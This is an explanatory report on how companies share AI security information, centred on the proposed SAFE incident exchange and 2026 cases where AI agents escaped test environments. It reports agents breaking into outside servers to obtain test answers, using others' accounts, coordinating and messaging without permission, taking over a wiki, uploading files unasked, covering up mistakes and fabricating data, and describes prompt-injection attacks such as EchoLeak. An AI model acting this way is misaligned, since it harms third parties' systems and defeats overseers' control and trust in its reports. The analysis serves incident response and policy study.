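# Industry Participation in Shared AI Security Frameworks

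## How companies share security information, and what AI agents add

Shared AI security frameworks are arrangements through which companies, many of them direct competitors, work together to protect AI systems and the software around them. Chip makers, cloud providers, security vendors, banks and AI developers take part. They usually act through a sharing body, meaning any organisation whose members exchange security information or agree on common practices. Some of these bodies only write guidance, while others handle secrets such as unpublished flaws in widely used software. Under a proposal from August 2026, members would also submit confidential accounts of what their own AI did wrong.

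Companies were sharing security information long before they had AI to protect. In the United States, a 1998 presidential directive encouraged the industries that run critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where members from one industry exchange security information. Financial firms started theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. Rival security vendors founded a similar body, the Cyber Threat Alliance, in 2014. Much of what these bodies share is threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack that others can search for, such as a malicious address or a file's fingerprint. If one bank traces a phishing email to a particular server, it can circulate the server's address and the other banks can block it the same morning. The bank reveals very little about itself, because the indicator describes the attacker.

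People who find flaws in products use a different route, called coordinated disclosure. They tell the product's maker in private, so that the maker can fix the flaw before anyone publishes it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a case from that year. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, give away confidential data. They told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw. The flaw, now called EchoLeak, has a number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

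Copilot was acting there as an AI agent, an AI model connected to tools so that it can act on computer systems over many steps. Because of agents, companies now talk about sharing information on incidents as well as indicators and flaws. An incident is an event in which an AI system, or an attack on one, causes unauthorised access, disruption or exposure of data. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and taken test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm, such as an agent's failed attempt to log in to a server outside its task.

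Organizations define AI incidents differently. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many regulators borrow, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damaged property. It calls events that could plausibly lead to such harm "hazards". If an agent enters a stranger's server and damages nothing, the OECD might therefore call the event a hazard while a security team calls it an incident. Because of these differences, counts from different organizations can't be added together.

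### Three kinds of joint work

Companies use the word "framework" for writing down common practices, coordinating the repair of software flaws, and pooling incident data. These activities require very different things from members.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) develops common practices for AI security. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024), by two Google security executives, announced plans for guidance on where AI models and their components come from, a framework to help defenders choose their investments, and a list of risks and controls with a checklist and scorecard. MITRE ATLAS, a similar project, is a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. Members of such projects contribute staff time and expertise,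 and can take part for years without telling rivals about their own security problems.

Akrites coordinates repairs to open source software, the freely available code that nearly every company runs and that small teams, often volunteers, maintain. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that houses open source projects, launched it that June with backing from cloud providers, banks, security firms and AI developers. A shared response team receives confidential reports of flaws, works out fixes with the maintainers and gets them into the original project before attackers can exploit the flaws. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites takes on that role.

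AI made this work urgent, because models now find flaws faster than people can repair them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 that the Linux kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Both accounts come from Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Repair work takes engineers and money from members, and a leak of unfixed flaws would be dangerous. But the flaws are mostly in code that all the members use and none of them owns, so reporting one doesn't embarrass any particular member.

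Pooling incident data is more awkward. MITRE made an early attempt in October 2024 with its AI Incident Sharing initiative. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident, and trusted contributors receive anonymised data about it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that train the most capable general AI models, followed in March 2025 with an agreement among its members. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons. This can involve disclosing weaknesses in their own products, such as a trick that defeats a model's safeguards. The members allow recipients to use the information only for safety and security purposes.

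The most ambitious attempt comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker NVIDIA launched in July 2026 to build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents. The Linux Foundation now runs it. On 4 August members of the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Under the plan in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The working group would look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and publish advice that others can test. SAFE remains a proposal, and in September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as a request for comments.

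SAFE also blurs a distinction that frontier developers want to keep. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, reserves "incident reporting" for formal notices to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria. "Information sharing" is the continuing, mostly voluntary exchange among companies and others, and the Forum thinks near misses usually belong there. SAFE has features of both because it would be a voluntary body with set criteria and deadlines.

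A company that reports its own incident gives rivals evidence that its product or staff failed, and it creates a document that a regulator or plaintiff might later want. The company has already learned what it can from the incident, so most of the benefit of reporting goes to others. The Forum's brief warns that sharing quickly loses value once members fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. According to undated slides on AI incident databases, hosted by the US standards agency NIST, companies collaborate on threats and vulnerabilities, but product liability makes accidents and malfunctions politically hard to discuss.

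SAFE's backers are more relaxed. The draft contains no formal safe harbour, meaning a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used to punish or sue the reporter. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the alliance is counting on the security industry's existing habit of sharing, and that an NVIDIA security executive said there had been very little pushback. But that habit developed largely around threat indicators, which are information about attackers, and it may not carry over to companies sharing information about themselves. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA's Mark Weatherford was asked in October whether members would really share with rivals, he acknowledged that some companies would wonder whether sharing was in their interest. He pointed to the number that had joined, but joining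 the alliance is a much smaller step than filing a report.

### A software flaw and an agent failure

An ordinary software flaw is a defect in a particular version of a program. Anyone who runs that version under the same conditions can usually reproduce the flaw, so the maker can write a patch and customers can check whether they have installed it. Security products can often detect an attack by matching it to a known pattern, called a signature. CVE numbers, coordinated disclosure and indicator feeds all depend on flaws being this stable.

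In one case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent put files online to get a browser citation without checking with the user first, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The account mentions no attacker and no broken program. The upload feature may have worked as its makers intended, and the problem was that the agent used it. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says more generally in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when a model finds and uses access it should not have had, there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish".

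Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out why agent incidents are hard to report. An agent's failure unfolds over a series of reasoning steps, tool calls and reads from memory, whereas an older AI system may fail on a single input and output. The agent also picks its tools, data sources and helper agents as it runs, so the combination that caused the failure may never have existed during testing. For example, an agent might read a web page containing a hidden instruction and then email a customer list to a stranger, even though the browser and email program both worked correctly and the agent had permission to use them. If someone runs the task again, the agent may ignore the instruction, because its behaviour can vary from run to run.

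Pustozerova and colleagues accept that this is a difference of degree. Older AI systems share some of these traits, and EchoLeak shows that an agent failure can be handled through the normal channel and receive a vulnerability number and a fix. But Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices on EchoLeak describe what happened without giving the information needed to tell how and why Copilot complied. Another company with its own email assistant could learn from them that such an attack works, but not which safeguard would have stopped it.

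*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Another 36% had no channel for reporting a flaw, so an outsider who sees one of their agents misbehave may have nobody to tell. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents one response, FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting AI flaws that is available as a demonstration.

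Companies that pool reports of agent incidents face a harder problem than missing channels, which is how to apply the reports to their own agents. Members can use a threat indicator, such as an address, by checking whether it appears in their logs. They can use a report about an agent only if their own agents might fail in the same way, and those agents may have different models, tools and permissions. Pustozerova and colleagues list whether incidents generalise as an open research question. SAFE's promise of shared lessons depends on incidents generalising often enough to justify the effort.

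Krell expects the most value from sharing near misses, since an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. That is plausible, and near misses should outnumber breaches. But they are also the easiest events to keep quiet, because usually nobody outside the company knows they happened. And if companies shared every odd login attempt, they could receive too many reports of little use. The Frontier Model Forum raises this concern about loosely defined sharing in general.

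### What an agent record contains

If companies have no patch or signature to share, the useful evidence is the agent record, which consists of the stored prompts, tool calls, permissions and outputs that show what an agent did. For example, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 actions after the July intrusion.

A full record of an agent's activity is large. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, the web pages and files the agent read, the reasoning text the model produced before acting, and each tool's replies. Pustozerova and colleagues add what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated the task, and which identity the agent used for each tool call. This detail helps identify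 the cause of a failure. A leaked file, for example, might result from a malicious tool, a hidden instruction in an email, or a permission that an administrator should not have granted, and each requires a different remedy.

Under the SAFE draft, members would preserve much of this, including prompts, traces, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Axios reports that Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compared the software around the model, which can observe everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder, and named NASA's aviation safety reporting system as the example for the programme. NASA's system is separate from flight recorders and collects written accounts from pilots, controllers and other aviation staff, while the recorders mainly serve accident investigators. An aircraft's data recorder stores readings such as altitude and speed, but an agent record stores whatever the agent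 read, which may include a customer's contracts, a patient's letters or the company's own source code. It may also include the developer's instructions and the design of its safeguards, both of which competitors would like to see.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles. Ezell and colleagues found that both collections lack the logs, system details and tool information that an investigator would need.

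Sometimes the record no longer exists. As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. The EU's AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromise introduced in small steps could last longer than that. Keeping everything for longer is expensive and creates a store of private data that could be stolen. Uber alone monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day with a tool that reconstructs what each agent did, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

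Ezell and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies put redacted logs in the report and keep the full ones for investigators who ask. Unlike redacting threat indicators, redacting agent logs can remove information that readers need. A bank can share a malicious address without attaching its own name, and the address is just as useful. But a customer's email may be what prompted an agent to act, and if the company removes it from the log, readers can no longer see why the agent acted.

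Pustozerova and colleagues prefer broad categories to free text in standardised reports, though they note that a rare combination of categories can still identify the company. They also describe hypothetical ways to abuse a pool. An attacker might cause an incident at a company so that the resulting report reveals the company's secrets. Even if a pool publishes only totals, a competitor could file carefully crafted reports and use the published totals to infer what happened to a rival.

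## Case reports: what companies told each other during the 2026 incidents

For several days in July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated the same incident without knowing it. A group of OpenAI's models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done on its servers, while OpenAI had the models' instructions, reasoning and messages. The two companies were in touch about the breach three days before either understood that their investigations were connected.

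### What each company could see in July

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected them with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, told customers that an autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. By then the company had removed the intruder, hired outside investigators and gone to law enforcement. It still didn't know whose agents they were, or whether they ran on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

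Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to work out what the intruder had touched from a log of its actions. The commercial models it tried first refused, because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job it would normally expect to take days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which puts the number at about 17,600. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

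Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it has some interest in telling this story. But it added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, and OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives security teams access to its models for defensive work. Any information-sharing body that collects agent records will face the same difficulty, because its members will want to use models to read them.

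OpenAI had more warning signs than Hugging Face but understood them later. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can attack computer systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents, although another team had seen some of them in May. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet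 the next day.

On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software behind the crashed service, about a flaw that the agents had found in it. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure and took about a day. It was less obvious whom OpenAI should tell that its agents were cooperating without permission and getting online. Other developers running similar tests could have used that information, including Anthropic, whose models had first broken into an outside organisation in April without anyone at Anthropic noticing.

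On 17 July, after Hugging Face had published its post, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in their own network, but they did not connect it to the breach. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after the intruder. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

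The companies made the connection using traditional threat indicators: credentials, an account and a server name. OpenAI's report doesn't make clear when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. If the two had compared such details on 17 July, they might have found the link sooner. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but it could have helped OpenAI, whose agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July.

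The indicators didn't show why the agents had intruded. Hugging Face worked out that they were probably looking for the answers to a test, but OpenAI had the reasoning text and messages that could confirm it. OpenAI could also see that the agents had used other people's accounts. By 28 July it had found four such accounts on four services in connection with the intrusion, and said it was notifying the services' owners (OpenAI, 2026).

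OpenAI's first public statement was more favorable to the company than its later ones. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate for the activity inside OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had discovered the break-in to its own systems and had published a post about it four days before OpenAI made the connection. In its August technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also estimated that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, after using what it learned from these agents to improve its monitors.

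### One disclosure leads to another

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Staff halted all cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

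Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion. One of the three was a security company. In the most serious case, the model had obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Hugging Face had caught its intruder without help, but these organisations might never have learned of theirs if Anthropic had not gone back through its logs.

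Anthropic had told Claude that the test environment had no internet connection, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, it did have one. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test run by Irregular, and an Irregular spokesperson traced this to the problem Anthropic had described the week before. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which covers both cases, notes that Google confirmed this only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

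SAFE depends on companies being able to learn from one another's agent incidents. In this case, at least Meta could, because it and the other company had relied on the same faulty environment. Lessons about a shared fault are fairly easy to transfer.

Anthropic also learned from a report about another company's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a high score. Anthropic then placed the model in simulated scenarios based partly on the Hugging Face intrusion, and thanked OpenAI for publishing the details. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models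 with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices, including cutting off internet access by default, checking that it is off before each evaluation, and ending any run that goes outside its permitted scope. Anthropic took these steps in response to public disclosure, without a confidential pool.

The disclosures were competitive as well as cooperative. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Claude had used a connection that people had left open, and Anthropic's newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. Those differences are relevant to preventing a repeat, but they also favour Anthropic.

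An outside tester has less reason to frame things this way. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, reported on a fictional hacking exercise that it had run 122 times. According to the news agency AAP, the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

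### Late notices

Australia heard about its incident much later. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. The portal held no personal records. (Early coverage, including KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), dated the event to 18 July.)

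Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. It attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

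OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after the email arrived. KBIA reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later and said the way OpenAI had given notice was unacceptable.

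The agency caused some of that delay. But OpenAI had reported an incident through a channel meant for flaws and described it as a "security vulnerability". The agency responded as it would to any tip about a flaw, by testing whether the flaw existed. The email did explain that a model had already used the flaw and what the model had read, and offered a briefing. A phone call to someone senior would probably have conveyed this faster.

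In another case, OpenAI did not disclose an incident until outsiders had published an account of it. On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which OpenAI's agents had taken over as a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Officials at OpenAI had known for weeks, according to a Reuters investigation summarised by the Israeli news site CTech. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company called for more openness about such incidents, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company promised a disclosure framework within weeks.

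OpenAI announced the framework on 16 September, saying it would track, investigate and disclose cases of "misalignment", its term for AI behaviour that goes against what people intended. These include models acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting such problems inside the company. OpenAI published six cases at the same time. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), they included the agent that put files online without checking, as well as models that covered up mistakes and made up data. The Medicare portal case was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier.

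The table gives the dates for these cases and one more, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. "Discovery" is the date the developer found out that its own model was involved.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days from the first breach | Same day |
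| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July; reached two of three | 30 July | About three months for the earliest | 3–4 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by Australia | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Google: three companies | May | No date given | No date given | 18 September, after a press inquiry | Unknown | Unknown |
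| OpenAI: German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before publication | No date given | 4 September, by researchers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police site | 18 July | No date given | No date given | 9 October | Unknown | Unknown |

The two fast notices show that a developer can warn a victim within days of finding an incident, but the same rows show that finding one can take much longer. The SAFE draft would set reporting deadlines, but a deadline that started at discovery would not have shortened the three months that Anthropic's earliest cases went unread in its logs.

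This table is not a sound basis for calculating a typical delay. The complete rows come from two companies' accounts of themselves and from documents that a senator had requested. The gaps are mostly in cases where a journalist or researcher found or reported the incident first, or where the developer published without giving a full chronology, and the delays in those cases may well have been longer. The cases also don't show whose agents behave worst. OpenAI appears most often, perhaps because its agents misbehave more, but it also reviewed billions of runs and attracted much outside scrutiny after July. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website that looked like the work of OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute them.

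The unpublished cases far outnumber the published ones. Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 26 September, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The AP's timeline, which runs to late October, has ten entries. According to Anews' summary of the Axios report, *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), the cases include agents getting round safeguards, leaving test environments and hijacking websites. Some happened in real use and others in internal testing, and most are not known to have done any harm.

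That number comes from unnamed sources and combines very different kinds of cases. It includes failed attempts, which would be near misses, and some tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. A developer could reasonably leave many of those tests out of a shared pool. But someone would have to sort through tens of thousands of cases to decide which ones other companies need to see. At present each developer does this itself, though it has an obvious interest in the result.

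### Outside adversaries and the companies' own failures

Rivals have found it easier to cooperate against outside threats. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchanged information through the Frontier Model Forum about distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer has no reason to be embarrassed when it catches someone copying its model this way, and the copier may be querying its rivals too. If one company recognises a cluster of accounts sending the kinds of questions a copier would need, the others can search for the same pattern, much as banks can when one of them circulates the address of a phishing server.

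The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* on its March 2025 information-sharing agreement reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The Forum has used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets on how models should handle biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful work. It also plans to try sharing information with frontier developers that are not members.

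The Forum reports that these exchanges have helped members make their models safer. It doesn't say how many took place, or name a flaw that a member fixed because a rival had warned it. Confidentiality explains some of these omissions, but outsiders have only the Forum's word that the exchanges helped.

Jailbreaks complicate the idea that companies share information only about adversaries, because a jailbreak also exposes a weakness in the company's own product. But an outsider has to exploit that weakness, and the same technique may work on a competitor's model, so the embarrassment is mild and every member has a reason to want the information. It is harder for a company to disclose that an agent broke into a stranger's server during a test, because the company was running the agent itself, the victim may be angry, and a competitor can respond, as Anthropic did, by explaining how its own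 case was less serious.

By July 2026 the Forum's agreement was more than a year old, yet Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had gone public. Late recognition seems to explain this better than reluctance to share. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident only on 20 July, so a private warning could have gained Anthropic a day at most. A warning in late May or early July might have gained it weeks, but the people who could have sent one did not yet understand what their agents were doing.

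The wiki is better evidence of reluctance, because officials at OpenAI knew about it for weeks and said nothing publicly. Google's case also suggests reluctance, but it is weaker evidence because there is no date for when Google found out. Both cases, however, concern only what the companies said publicly. The distillation exchange was private, and Google or OpenAI could likewise have told other developers in confidence without leaving any trace that an outsider would find.

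Anthropic's July review is the main evidence against the hypothesis. Anthropic looked for its own failures, told organisations that had noticed nothing, and published within a week. It did this just after OpenAI had received the worst of the publicity, which must have made the decision easier. The cases together give the hypothesis some support, but they are few, and their circumstances differ too much to distinguish unwillingness to report from failure to notice. SAFE would ask companies to report their own agents' failures before a victim or a reporter finds them, and Anthropic's review comes closest to doing so.

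## Membership records: which kinds of company join which body

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all trained models that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. In October, none of the four was on the member list of the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members wrote the SAFE draft. The list did include Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, and JFrog, whose software contained a flaw that OpenAI's agents had found. If SAFE opened only to the alliance's current members, it would include companies that had to respond to what the agents did, but none of the four developers that ran them.

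All four of those developers do belong to other bodies, including CoSAI and the Frontier Model Forum, and all except Meta helped found Akrites. The table gives examples from five membership lists, sorted by type of business. An asterisk marks a company that joined CoSAI after its launch.

| Type of company | Open Secure AI Alliance (25 October 2026) | CoSAI (founders, July 2024) | Akrites (25 June 2026) | Frontier Model Forum (March 2025) | MITRE AI Incident Sharing (October 2024) |
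|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and hardware | NVIDIA, Intel, Samsung Electronics, Dell | NVIDIA, Intel, Dell* | NVIDIA | None | Intel |
| Networking and telecoms | Cisco, Nokia, SK Telecom | Cisco | Cisco, Ericsson, Vodafone | None | Verizon Business |
| Endpoint and cloud security | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Wiz, Zscaler | Wiz, Trend Micro*, Zscaler* | Zscaler | None | CrowdStrike |
| Model hosting | Hugging Face, Fireworks AI | None | None | None | None |
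| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Frontier and other model developers | Mistral, Cohere, SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Cohere, Meta* | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | None |
| Enterprise software | SAP, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Red Hat | IBM | IBM, Red Hat | None | None |
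| Banks and other users | Capital One, Visa, Uber | PayPal, EY* | Citi, JPMorganChase | None | Citigroup, JPMorganChase |

The lists were compiled up to two years apart, so a company missing from an older column may have joined since. The CoSAI column lists the 14 founding sponsors that CoSAI names and a few companies that joined later, most of them taken from the Journal of Cyber Policy's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro*. The MITRE column differs most from the others because it lists companies that collaborated on the research project behind the incident-sharing initiative, which are not necessarily the ones that submit incidents or receive the anonymised data.

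Large companies are also hard to sort by type. Google sells cloud services and trains frontier models, so it appears in two rows. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, and NVIDIA sells chips and publishes several families of open models.

Microsoft is the only company in all five columns. Amazon, Cisco, IBM and NVIDIA are in the alliance and helped found both CoSAI and Akrites. These companies sell to nearly everyone else in the table and have enough staff to send people to several bodies. A small company that appears in only one column may have chosen that body carefully, or it may have had only one person available.

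Banks are most visible in bodies whose members repair software. Citi and JPMorganChase helped found Akrites. JPMorganChase and another bank, BNY, prompted the creation of Athena, a coalition run by the software security company Chainguard. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they had used frontier models to find flaws in open source packages but could not fix them at the scale required. Eleven financial companies were early adopters of Lightwell, a patching service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, but they are at least partly customers. Of those eleven, only Visa was on the alliance's October list.

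This fits the difference between repair and incident reporting, since a bank that reports a flaw in shared code reveals little about itself. But the alliance mostly publishes open tools, which a bank can use without joining. Banks have also shared security information with one another through FS-ISAC for more than 25 years, and may see no need to share it with a chip maker as well.

### From 37 names to a queue

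NVIDIA launched the alliance on 27 July 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published that day, lists 37 members, including NVIDIA and the foundation itself. Muncaster's *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026) puts the number at nearly 40. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* reports 27 founding members, which does not match the published list.

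Eight days later, NVIDIA reported more than 120 members. Amazon joined that day, and NVIDIA announced Visa's membership in the same post. Other newcomers included security vendors such as Check Point, Fortinet and SentinelOne, hardware makers such as Intel and Lenovo, and the model developers Mistral and Cohere. Some newcomers weren't companies, including EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and vLLM, an open source project that produces software for running models.

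Growth then seems to have stopped. NVIDIA kept adding names to its original launch post, and on 25 October the list there had 122, including all 37 from July. NVIDIA called them all "inaugural partners", so the list doesn't show who joined before the launch and who joined after. NVIDIA may have stopped updating the post when it gave up control of the alliance in September, in which case some later members would be missing.

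A vetting backlog also suggests that admissions slowed. Tech.eu reports that in October NVIDIA's Mark Weatherford told an audience in Prague that the Linux Foundation had a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of companies to vet. He didn't give the criteria, saying only that there were some companies, countries or organisations "you may not want" in the alliance. NVIDIA had taken in about 85 members in eight days, which can't have left much time to check them. The foundation appears to be slower, and perhaps more careful.

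A long queue would also mean that the October list understates interest in the alliance, since some companies missing from it may have applied. Slow admission is probably a good sign for a body that plans to handle confidential incident reports, because each new member is another place a report could leak from.

According to The Stack, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after its launch. The foundation, which had been a partner from the start, issued a press release on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026). Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes the move as a way to put the work under neutral governance. Neutral governance matters to NVIDIA's competitors, who might hesitate to bring their security problems to a group that NVIDIA runs.

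The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page does not make clear what its neutral governance consists of. On the page, the alliance invites companies, researchers and governments to contribute tools or research, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers, and links to the Linux Foundation's enrolment system. The page has no charter, fee schedule or list of board members, and the only kind of membership it mentions is "inaugural partner".

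CoSAI charges its members dues, which pay for administration, events and technical services. Its *Mission and Scope* gives each sponsoring organisation one vote on the governing board, so a large sponsor such as Google has the same vote as a start-up sponsor. The board approves official work products and also includes a representative of the technical steering committee.

Each Akrites member must provide between one and ten engineers and pay a fee based on its membership tier (Associate, General or Premier), according to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. Ericsson has said that it joined as a Premier member. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, also provides seed money.

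An alliance that publishes open tools can manage for a while with loose rules, since anyone can inspect the code and decide whether to use it. SAFE would need firmer rules because somebody would have to decide who may read a confidential report and what to do if a member leaks it. The SAFE draft recommends independent governance so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings, but a prospective member would also want to know who appoints the people in charge.

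### Subsidiaries and double counting

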